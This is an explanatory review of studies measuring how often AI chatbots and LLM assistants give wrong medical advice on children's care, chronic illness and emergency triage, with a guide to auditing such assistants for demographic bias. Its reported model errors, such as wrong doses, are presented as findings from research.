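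All three models consistently told parents to consult an orthopedic surgeon. This presumably limits the harm, since a chatbot's answer alone can't lead to a child having surgery. It helps less when a parent spends the three months before the next appointment believing that an earlier scan missed something.

Evaluators need different methods to find these two faults. Anyone who looks at the X-ray can see that there is no artificial hip. Advice that is correct for adults, or for children with a more severe form of the illness, will pass a check against a textbook, so evaluators have to know the child's age, weight and severity of illness to judge whether the advice suits that child. A hallucination rate based only on factual accuracy would miss much of what worries pediatricians.

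### Answers drawn from the child's own record

Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, tested a chatbot based on GPT-4o with 14 parents of children in intensive care between August and December 2024. Unlike general chatbots, it could answer questions about the parent's own child, because the lead researcher pasted the child's recent notes, test results and medication list into its instructions before each session. The parent then used it alone for ten minutes, and afterward the researcher went through the transcript with the parent to address possible errors.

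The reviewers judged eight of the chatbot's 1,225 sentences (0.7%) to be wrong. They rated all eight as minor, meaning unlikely to cause harm and easy to clarify. The errors included a mistaken reason for a medication and inaccuracies in clinical nuance.

This per-sentence error rate is the most encouraging in the pediatric research, but the 14 conversations contained eight errors, more than one for every two parents. If the errors were spread at random, about 44% of conversations would contain at least one. None of the conversations contained a serious error, but a sample this small is compatible with serious errors in up to 23% of conversations.

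The lead researcher and the clinician responsible for the child's orders graded the sentences separately, and a third intensive-care doctor settled their 30 disagreements. All eight errors were among those 30 sentences. The first two reviewers therefore had not agreed on the grade for any of the errors, despite an overall agreement score of 0.98, so they probably missed some others.

Hunter and colleagues did not report omissions, which could matter more than false statements in intensive care. An update could leave out a new infection even if every sentence in it were true. A researcher also chose which parts of the record to paste in. A system that drew on the record automatically would have to handle old notes and discontinued drugs without that help.

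### Diagnosis

The best-known figure on pediatric diagnosis, an 83% error rate for ChatGPT, is nearly three years old. In January 2024, researchers at Cohen Children's Medical Center reported that ChatGPT had misdiagnosed 72 of 100 pediatric cases and given too broad a diagnosis in another 11. Axios' *ChatGPT had a high error rate for pediatric cases* reports that more than half of the incorrect diagnoses were at least in the right organ system. A legal article from June 2026, *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, still cites the 83% rate to argue that children are at particular risk from medical AI.

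That figure is a poor guide to later models. Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a study at a children's hospital in Barcelona in which Launes and colleagues compared four models with 78 clinicians on 50 real cases, half of them rare diseases. OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, named the right diagnosis first 60% and 59% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the clinicians. When the models could list five possibilities, they included the right one about 78% of the time.

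The error rates of 83% and 40% come from different cases, so the fall between them is not an exact measure of progress. The 2024 study used published case challenges, which journals tend to choose for their difficulty. The clinicians in the newer study worked from written summaries and couldn't examine the child, ask another question or wait to see what happened, so 48.2% is not their error rate at work.

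Contemporary Pediatrics presents Launes and colleagues' highest figure, 94.3%, as the accuracy of AI combined with human expertise, but also calls it a "union accuracy", which suggests that a case counted as solved if either the model or the clinicians had named the disease. If so, doctors using a model would reach that accuracy only if they always accepted its diagnosis when it was right and they were wrong, and never gave up a correct diagnosis because of it. AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *Pediatric Investigation Study Finds AI and Clinicians Together Improve Pediatric Diagnosis*, also acknowledges that the models' answers varied.

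Models that are accurate by themselves may not help doctors diagnose better when used as assistants. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (Zhu, Bian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier trial evidence that doctors' diagnoses did not measurably improve with such help.

Zhu and colleagues built PEDIASBench, a test covering 211 childhood diseases, and ran 12 models on it. On exam questions with one right answer, the best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored above 90% at the level of a trainee doctor and almost 89% at the senior level. On questions with several right answers, no model scored above 44%, though the top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that gives partial credit. It usually chose most of the right options but missed one or added a wrong one. The missing option might be a blood test that a child needed before starting a drug.

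The second part of PEDIASBench tested diagnosis and treatment with more than 200 real cases in two stages, at the first visit and after test results had arrived. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 0.58. Most of the score came from the share of experts' key points that an answer mentioned, and the rest from its similarity to a reference answer, so 0.58 doesn't mean that it got 58% of cases right. The instructions told the models to answer "briefly", which would make them leave out key points. Zhu and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning modes of models that had them, so the products families and doctors use may do better.

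Smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers are also fairly good at exams. *Assessing the capability of large language models* (Chanci, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 100 questions about pediatric intensive care. Llama-3.3-70B got 78% right and the much smaller Phi-4 got 75%, scores comparable to those of six doctors training in the specialty. The models did well on ethics but poorly on calculations.

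### Calculating, checking and choosing a dose

The larger commercial models had already done better on arithmetic. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine dose calculations to 101 pediatric and neonatal nurses and three models in the summer of 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 got all nine right, the nurses averaged 93%, and the small Llama 3 8B got 66%.

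Nine correct answers are compatible with a true error rate as high as 34%, so the test can't show that either model is more reliable than a nurse. More importantly, a calculation question supplies the weight, the drug and the dose per kilogram. In real care, someone has to choose the drug, make sure the weight is current, and check for kidney disease and the maximum dose. A model could multiply perfectly and still give a dangerous answer because an earlier step was wrong.

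Scores fell when researchers asked models to find mistakes in prescriptions. Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, wrote 60 pediatric cases and put one error (a wrong dose, frequency or drug) in each of 30. When tested in English in August 2025, Copilot judged 86.7% of the cases correctly, GPT-5 81.7%, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76.7% each. GPT-4o missed eight of the 30 errors. Abu-Farha and colleagues warn that the model's perfect score on dose calculations does not carry over to prescribing in general.

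Copilot found 29 of the 30 errors but also wrongly flagged seven of the 30 correct prescriptions. Half the test prescriptions contained errors, a much higher share than in real practice. If one in 20 did, Copilot would flag about 270 of every 1,000 prescriptions at these rates, and only about 48 of those would contain an error, so a busy pharmacist would soon start to ignore it. The test cases were also simpler than real ones, with complete information and at most one error each.

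GPT-5 judged 13 of 15 hormone-related cases in children correctly, but only 9 of 15 respiratory ones. With so few cases, the difference may be due more to the particular questions than to how well the model handles long-term conditions such as diabetes or asthma.

Choosing a dose for a very sick child is harder still. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free assistants for antibiotic doses in three invented cases of kidney failure: a 25-year-old woman, an 11-year-old boy and a 2-year-old girl. Both children were on continuous dialysis. Six researchers each put the same questions to every assistant between July and September 2025. The team had worked out its own doses from the literature, and agreement with them ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence. These averages include the adult case as well as the two children's.

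OpenEvidence did best on the dosing test but worst on safety in the hypospadias study. One plausible reason is that specialists wrote the dosing questions in technical language and asked for information that a medical search tool is good at finding. The parents' questions required judgment about urgency and about which research applied to their son.

The assistants' answers were also inconsistent. When one researcher asked ChatGPT the same questions three times in new sessions, the highest daily dose was on average almost six times the lowest. For OpenEvidence, it was one and a half times the lowest. These averages come from very few cases, but a sixfold difference in an antibiotic dose would be unacceptable for even one child.

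One of Claude's answers for the 2-year-old correctly calculated how fast the girl's body and the dialysis machine would clear the drug, but then recommended 320 to 400 milligrams a day, at most half of what the literature supports for her weight of 10 kilograms. When the answer restated the dose as an hourly rate, it misplaced the decimal point, making the rate ten times too high for that dose. A nurse who followed the daily figure would underdose a child with a suspected infection, and one who followed the hourly figure would give at least two and a half times the recommended amount.

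Hambrick and colleagues also checked whether the real sources that the assistants cited suited the patient's age. OpenEvidence's and Perplexity's always did, while ChatGPT's did in 10 of 14 answers and Copilot's in 12 of 14. The other ChatGPT and Copilot answers relied on real research about patients of the wrong age. ChatGPT never stated that it might be unable to answer reliably. Experts disagree about these doses, which may justify some of the mismatches but doesn't justify the variation between repeated answers.

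### Pressure from anxious parents

Most of these tests used calm, well-formed questions. A frightened parent may demand a definite answer, say that the family can't afford a doctor, or tell the chatbot to drop its disclaimers. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, tested three older open models on 300 pediatric questions, some of which included this kind of pressure. On average, answers to the questions with pressure scored no lower for safety than answers to the others, and one model's answers scored higher.

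This is mildly reassuring, but the scoring was crude. A program gave points for phrases such as "see a doctor" and for avoiding firm diagnoses and doses, so an answer could score well without being correct or useful. The program also reported that no response recognized an emergency, although words like "immediately" would have counted and the models were told to send emergencies to a hospital. A fault in the program seems more likely than a failure on every question. The comparison used only 30 pressured questions, although the set supposedly contained 150.

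The largest of the three models Zolfaghari tested has the highest average safety score, about 10.5 out of 15, if technical failures are excluded. The hosting service was limiting traffic, so 24 questions never reached that model, and the study gave each a safety score of zero. These zeros lowered the model's average to 9.7 and led to Zolfaghari's conclusion that smaller models can be safer than larger ones.

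### What researchers have not measured

The studies above mostly used invented questions or selected cases. Huang and colleagues looked for research that used text from children's actual care, such as clinic notes and scan reports, and found 40 studies up to July 2025. All of them analyzed existing records, and none tested a model that clinicians were using in their work, so this research can't show how often a doctor catches a model's error or how often an error reaches a child.

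Only 12 of the 40 studies analyzed the models' errors. The other 28 may report how often a model was right but not whether its mistakes were trivial. Two studies broke results down by patient subgroup, and one tested for unfair differences between groups. Of the 26 studies in which more than one person labeled the data, nine reported how well the labelers agreed.

Twenty-four pediatric studies did not specify the children's age groups, and only nine clearly included any children from birth to age five. An average for "pediatric patients" could therefore be based largely on teenagers, for whom advice meant for adults is much less likely to be harmful than it is for young children.

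Long-term illness is also poorly covered. Huang and colleagues list endocrinology, gastroenterology, rheumatology and allergy among the underrepresented specialties, and doctors in these fields treat many of the children with diabetes, bowel disease, arthritis and severe allergies. The review also did not cover ambient scribes, which pediatric practices increasingly use, so it gives no error rate for the tool most likely to be used to write in a child's record today.

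## How often answers about long-term illness are wrong

Serugunda and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of LLMs in chronic-disease care, which they found in a search that ended in January 2025. Twenty-eight of the studies dealt with adults, and 14 were about diabetes. The reviewers list inaccurate or inconsistent answers as a problem in 18 of the 29 studies (62%).

That figure is the share of studies, not the share of answers that were wrong. A study that found one wrong answer in a hundred counts the same as one that found fifty, and a study that never looked for errors counts as having no problem. Several of the 29 studies tested whether a model could predict who would develop a disease, which is little evidence of the quality of advice a patient would get. The share could rise even as assistants improved, if researchers checked more carefully.

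Studies of language models for long-term illness often don't check for hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* covers 11 studies of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, and only two of them counted hallucinations. One found no fabrications in 60 answers to caregivers. In the other, two models extracted cognitive test scores from clinical notes. GPT-4 invented 3 scores and LLaMA-2 invented 27, but the comparison favored GPT-4 because the answer key was GPT-4's own output after human correction. The other nine studies measured qualities such as readability, usability and agreement with guidelines, and an answer can do well on some of these measures and still contain a false dose.

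### General questions about heart failure

For *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (2026), Qin, Shao and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Copilot and Perplexity the same 108 common questions about heart failure in August 2025. Two reviewers checked all 432 answers against an American guideline and other evidence. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a clinically meaningful statement that contradicted the guideline, lacked support, overgeneralized or could mislead a patient.

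Forty answers (9.3%) met this definition, with rates ranging from 5.6% for DeepSeek to 14.8% for Perplexity. The reviewers rated none as high severity, a grade they reserved for statements that could encourage unsafe action, delay emergency care or contradict core treatment. The two products that searched the web, Perplexity and Copilot, had the highest rates, but four products are too few to show that searching was the cause.

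The published significance tests imply that whenever ChatGPT or DeepSeek gave a faulty answer to a question, Perplexity did too. Patients who check one chatbot against another may therefore get less protection than they expect, though the two answers may contain different mistakes. Because the faulty answers overlap so much, the effective sample size is closer to 108, the number of questions, than to 432, the number of answers. Severe errors could therefore still occur on up to about 3% of questions, even though none were found.

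*Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* reports that models gave worse answers to less straightforward questions. One question mentioned a sudden weight gain of 5 kilograms and swelling in both legs, which are typical signs of worsening heart failure. A model listed kidney and liver causes and recommended drinking plenty of water, although patients with heart failure are advised to restrict fluids. Another question asked about TASH, a procedure that reduces overgrown heart muscle, and one model described a synthetic opioid that does not exist. A patient could discover with a quick search that the opioid is invented, but has less reason to check the advice to drink water because it sounds like common sense.

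Human evaluators rated 13.4% of Claude's answers and 12.3% of Sonar Pro's as having significant errors or being unsuitable. For the other models, the share was between 2.2% and 6.0%.

### Recognizing an emergency

People with a long-term illness also have to decide when worsening symptoms have become an emergency. Within days of ChatGPT Health's launch in January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it made that decision (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

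The team wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and test results. They ran these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which gave 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Every prompt required the model to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians had set the correct level from clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, the "edge cases", they accepted two neighboring levels.

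Emergency care was the only correct choice for 64 of the answers, which came from only two cases, one of diabetic ketoacidosis and one of asthma. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 (52%), and in all 33 it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when the body has too little insulin to use sugar and burns fat instead, causing acids called ketones to build up in the blood. The patient, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes, was thirsty and mildly nauseated, and had test results that met the definition of the condition. Even a mild case needs emergency care because it can worsen quickly and treatment with insulin and fluids requires repeated blood tests.

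The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. The patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. People usually breathe fast during an asthma attack, which lowers their carbon dioxide. A raised level suggests that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately, which doctors call impending respiratory failure.

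ChatGPT Health had the facts right in both cases. In one, it described the carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the other, it correctly identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis but still advised waiting for an appointment. A hallucination count would not have included these errors because they were errors of judgment rather than fabrications.

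The 52% under-triage rate depends heavily on which emergencies the team chose. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures and ketoacidosis for five. When the team later tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the model chose emergency care in all 128 answers. Including those answers would lower the rate to 17%. The number 960 also overstates the variety of the test. In comments published with the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a reviewer objected that most of the variations barely affected the answers (race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect), so the 16 versions of a case were closer to repeated runs than to separate tests.

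Playing down the symptoms affected the model's advice only in the edge cases. The advice differed from the model's baseline in 32 of 240 answers when a friend or relative made light of the problem, and in 8 of 240 otherwise. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another. The raw counts give a ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because the statistical model compares answers within the same case.

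Only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care, and 3 of the 480 edge-case answers fell below the lowest acceptable level. In the clear cases, under-triage was no more common when someone played down the symptoms. The 11.7 figure therefore does not mean that a dismissive relative makes a missed emergency 11.7 times as likely.

The team also tested how ChatGPT Health responded to suicidal thoughts, including in patients with long-standing depression. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". Judging by the counts, they seem to have been more erratic than inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts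 but no method.

### Whether the answer format caused the failures

According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson said the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health, which is built for conversations with follow-up questions rather than for a verdict on a single message. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of users had access and that the company was still working on safety.

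In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They used the original prompt and a version in a patient's own words. The models answered the patient version either with one letter or in ordinary prose, and two LLMs then assigned each prose answer to one of the four levels.

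The table shows how many answers to the emergency vignettes were under-triaged. A range means that the two LLM judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, one letter | Six models, patient's words, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
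| Ketoacidosis with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 |

Prose answers had an under-triage rate of 50%, compared with 17% for the original prompt and 21% for a single letter in reply to the patient's words. This suggests that having to choose a letter did not cause the failures, although much of the increase may come from the scoring. The prose answers typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, ketones were high or the patient could not measure them. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges scored this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them appropriate and safe, but their safety depends on the patient reading to the end and carrying out the check.

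Requiring a model to answer with a letter can still cause failures in particular cases. In a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded from such results that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim that this is true in general.

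The format also cannot explain why ChatGPT Health did so badly on the asthma case with test results, because the six other models received the same prompt and never under-triaged it. The more likely cause is the model behind the product, a small version of GPT-5 according to the original study's log, or how OpenAI had set it up. The symptom-only asthma case is harder to interpret because all six models did badly on it in every format, and the reviewing physician doubted that emergency care was the only defensible answer.

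Neither team let a model ask a question and receive a reply, so OpenAI's main objection remains untested. About 37% of the prose answers contained a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment.

### Medication advice from real records

Someone who has been ill for decades may have a medical record with thousands of entries, far more than the few lines of history in a triage vignette. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of 277 adults in northwest England. The model had to identify medication problems that needed action and propose what to do, and an experienced clinician judged its output.

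The model flagged all 206 patients who the clinician judged had a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. A vendor could truthfully report this as 96% accuracy. But the model identified the problems fully correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and in only 71 (34% of the 206) did it also propose the right action. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, the model was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

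Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual errors. In three cases, for example, the model wrongly described a brand of angina tablet as containing a blood thinner, an opioid or a different type of heart drug. The other 86% were failures to apply medical knowledge to the patient's situation. One frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them, which might have been good advice for a younger patient. Another patient took two strengths of the blood-pressure drug ramipril. The model flagged this as a duplication and recommended stopping one, but the patient needed both to make up the intended dose.

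The clinician's ratings were also lower for patients on more drugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The medication reviews were least reliable for the patients who had the most to gain from them, though the researchers could not separate the effect of the number of drugs from that of age or other illnesses.

A clinician estimated what would happen if someone followed the faulty advice without checking it. About 48% of the failures would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could cause severe harm because the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, which the patient needed to control their heart rate.

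The 46.9% may be too pessimistic for ordinary patients. Normand and colleagues deliberately included many complex cases, and the model received only coded entries, without free-text notes, and could not ask for more information. They also prompted it to recommend a specific action. But the clinician could see the model's answer when judging each case, which probably inflated agreement. After running the model again, the researchers estimated that its decision about whether to flag a patient would match its earlier one about 88% of the time, which is lower than the clinician's 96% agreement with the model.

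### How a stopped drug becomes a current one

The model in this study sometimes acted on old information without checking whether it still applied. Walter, an invented 71-year-old patient with heart failure, shows how such a mix-up can grow.

Walter's January clinic note lists spironolactone, a tablet that helps a weak heart but can raise potassium to dangerous levels. In March, a blood test shows that his potassium is too high, and a nurse phones to tell him to stop taking the drug. The nurse writes a note about the call, but nobody removes spironolactone from his medication list.

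Clinic notes and medication lists often differ. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 medication entries from clinic notes with the structured medication history and found that only 16.7% had an exact match at the same visit. Most of the mismatches may not be mistakes, since the two sources use different names for drugs and staff update them at different times. But an assistant that reads both has to choose which one to rely on when they differ.

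In June, Walter asks an assistant with access to his record which drugs he takes. It finds spironolactone in the January note and on the medication list, and tells him it is a current medication. The drug and the patient are real, but the information is out of date.

Models often make mistakes about dates. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes an LLM system that builds timelines from the notes of patients with mental illness. Human reviewers found at least one timing error in 50 of 52 notes. In 151 instances, the system's label tied a medication from before the hospital stay to the admission, though many of these labels might be harmless. An automated judge missed 169 of 175 errors of this type, including some about patient demographics. The judge counted 602 timing errors in total and the reviewers counted 608, so comparing only the totals would have made the judge look reliable.

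In July, a new blood test shows that Walter's potassium is normal, which is because he no longer takes spironolactone. He is still short of breath and asks the assistant whether his treatment could be improved. The assistant treats the test result as evidence that spironolactone is safe for him and suggests asking about a higher dose.

In August, a drafting tool copies the medication list into a new clinic note. The false entry now has a recent date and appears in one more document, so the next reader has more reason to trust it. Walter, who still has half a box of the tablets at home, might notice the mistake, but he might also conclude that his doctors want him to take them again.

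Drafting tools can also introduce false entries themselves. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes, describes a patient who recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7%. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. The scribe recorded this as a definite 7.0%, a common treatment target, so a later reader could conclude that the patient's diabetes was better controlled than it was. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and the note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

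### Errors carried from one conversation to the next

Some assistants store facts from earlier conversations. This spares patients from repeating their history, but one stored error can affect every later answer that depends on it. So a few patients could receive bad advice repeatedly even if the average error rate is low.

Külçe, Esen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, describe how a memory that only adds information can return outdated information. If a patient's dose changes from 10 to 5 milligrams, both doses remain in storage, and a search may return the old one. The paper cites LongMemEval, a test of memory in chat assistants, as evidence that commercial models often fail to replace outdated information.

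Külçe and colleagues' own assistant for long-term care marks an old fact as superseded when a new one contradicts it, and keeps the old version for later checks. They tested its memory in ten conversations simulating one patient's week. It consistently recalled details such as the name of the patient's neurologist, but they do not report how often it relied on outdated information. A week is also much shorter than the months over which Walter's mistake developed. There therefore seems to be no direct evidence on how often assistants carry medical errors forward in real long-term care.

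## Testing whether patient groups are treated differently

A hospital can test an assistant for demographic bias in two ways. A counterfactual audit shows whether advice changes when only the patient's stated identity or circumstances change. Comparing error rates shows whether the assistant makes more mistakes for one group in actual use. The audit needs only a few hundred invented cases and some automated prompts. The comparison requires clinicians to read thousands of real conversations, but it can reveal problems that the invented cases miss.

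### Changing one detail in a case

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide a clear template for such an audit. They gave each LLM descriptions of children arriving at an emergency department and asked it to assign an urgency level from the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (stable and unlikely to need tests or procedures). Then they added one phrase, such as "uninsured", and asked again, leaving the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings unchanged.

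The shift is the new level minus the baseline level, so a positive shift means that the model now rates the child as less urgent. Here are the results for ten invented children:

| Child's problem | Baseline level | Level with "uninsured" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy after a head injury | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Wheezing at night | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Ear pain | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Cut hand | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Six other children | 2 to 5 | same as baseline | 0 each |

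Four of the ten answers changed, a change rate of 40%. Two children moved to a less urgent level (20% under-triage) and two to a more urgent one (20% over-triage). The average shift is (2 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 10, or +0.1. The average size of a shift, ignoring its sign, is 5 / 10, or 0.5.

An average shift can hide large individual changes. The average of +0.1 here includes a drowsy child with a head injury who dropped two triage levels. This also happens with real models. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 41% of Aljohani and colleagues' comparisons, but its average shift was only −0.009 because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. For safety, the under-triage rate and the number of shifts of more than one level matter most.

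These measures compare the model's answers with and without the added phrase, not with the correct answers. If the baseline urgency level was too high, a shift to a lower one may be a correction. If a hospital's clinicians have set the correct level for each case, the hospital can also count how often adding the phrase turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Adding text can change a model's answer regardless of the text's meaning. One small model in the audit changed 19.6% of its answers when an added phrase described the child as uninsured, and 19.9% when it described the child as commercially insured. Comparing the "uninsured" answers with answers given without a phrase could therefore make a general sensitivity to wording look like bias, so it is better to compare them with the "commercially insured" answers.

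A model could also pass the audit by ignoring everything added to the case. To rule this out, the researchers added facts that should change the urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure, their most stable model moved every case to a more urgent level.

An auditor can also compare a model's explanations. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the pronouns in medical questions and found that GPT-4.1 sometimes kept the same diagnosis but emphasized different risk factors or left out a diagnostic step. A model's explanations may also change when the same question is repeated word for word, but the reported scores compare only versions with different pronouns.

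### The noise floor

A change rate means little without the noise floor, which is how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps, makes different decisions when given an identical description of the patient. The agent handled simulated emergency visits, from triage through tests and treatment to the final notes. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared every pair of those runs on six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, a floor of 8.7%.

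The floor varied widely between decisions. It was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor explained the differences. Of the two smallest models of known size, one had the lowest floor and the other had the highest. A hospital therefore can't use a floor measured on another product or apply one average to every decision.

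An audit also has to measure the floor on its own cases. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the agent decided the same way all ten times, so nearly all the instability came from a minority of borderline situations. A set of easy cases would have a much lower floor. The 8.7% is also imprecise because it comes from only sixteen cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.6% to 11.7%.

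Setting the temperature to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. Answers from a model run by an outside company still disagreed with each other in 2.3% of comparisons. An audit should use the settings that patients will get, because an audit at temperature zero can miss bias that appears at a product's normal setting. Suppose a phrase raises the chance that the model advises waiting from 5% to 40%. At temperature zero the model would probably give its more likely answer with or without the phrase, so the audit would find no change, even though the product would tell many more patients to wait in real use.

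A stable model's answers may still change with irrelevant wording, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend two further controls. One adds a harmless personal detail, such as eye color. The other adds an invented nationality to test whether any unusual word changes the answers. If eye color changes as many answers as race does, the audit has not found racial bias.

### Reading a 12% change rate

Suppose a hospital gives a model two versions of each of 500 cases. One describes the patient as privately insured and the other as covered by Medicaid, the American public program for people with low incomes. The model's advice on whether to go to the emergency department differs between the versions in 60 cases, or 12%.

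If the noise floor is 2.5% for both versions, chance would produce about 12 or 13 changes, so 60 is strong evidence that the model reacts to the insurance wording. If the floor is 12%, chance would produce about 60, so the result is no evidence of bias. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), an audit of customer-service scoring, found two real models with similar change rates, 10.57% and 10.88%, but noise floors of 0% and 9%, respectively.

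A model can treat two patient groups differently and still have a change rate close to the floor. Let *p* be the chance that the model advises waiting under one description of the patient, and *q* the chance under the other. Two runs of the first description differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the floor for that description. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected change rate between descriptions is the average of the two floors plus (*p* − *q*)². Because the difference is squared, a small gap between *p* and *q* barely raises the change rate.

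Suppose a model gives privately insured patients with an emergency the advice to wait in 1% of runs, and gives Medicaid patients with the same emergency that advice in 11%, eleven times as often. The floors, or how often two runs of the same prompt disagree, are about 2% and 20%, which average 10.8%. The squared difference between the two groups' rates adds one percentage point, so the answer changes 11.8% of the time when the insurance is switched. An auditor who compared this change rate with the average floor would see little difference, and one who had measured only the Medicaid floor would find the rate reassuringly low.

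The bias shows in the direction of the changes. In 1,000 such cases, about 118 answers would differ. Only the Medicaid patient would be told to wait in about 109 of them, and only the privately insured patient in about 9. If insurance had no effect, the split would be roughly even. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split this uneven would be by chance, and it needs only one run of each version per case.

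The test can miss a difference when there are too few cases. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues where every case shifted by ten percentage points, the test detected the shift 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. It can also miss effects that cancel out, for instance if a model is more cautious with Medicaid patients who have chest pain but less cautious with those who have asthma. The most dangerous conditions justify running each version many times and looking at the cases one by one.

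### Stated identity or a name

The auditor has to decide how to signal who the patient is. Stating it directly ("a Black woman", "uninsured") makes clear what changed, and may be the only practical way to signal insurance or housing status. But Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that developers train models to respond carefully to such labels. A stated label may therefore produce a more guarded answer than the model would give in ordinary use.

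A name is closer to what a real message contains, but it is a weaker signal of demographic group. Names also suggest social class, and the model may not associate a name with the group the auditor intended.

An audit that uses names to signal identity needs several names per group, because a model may respond to a particular name rather than to the group. In Young and Matthews' audit, the model Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men when only names signaled identity. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. On a ten-point scale, other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the audit, the effect of his name would have looked like a difference between groups.

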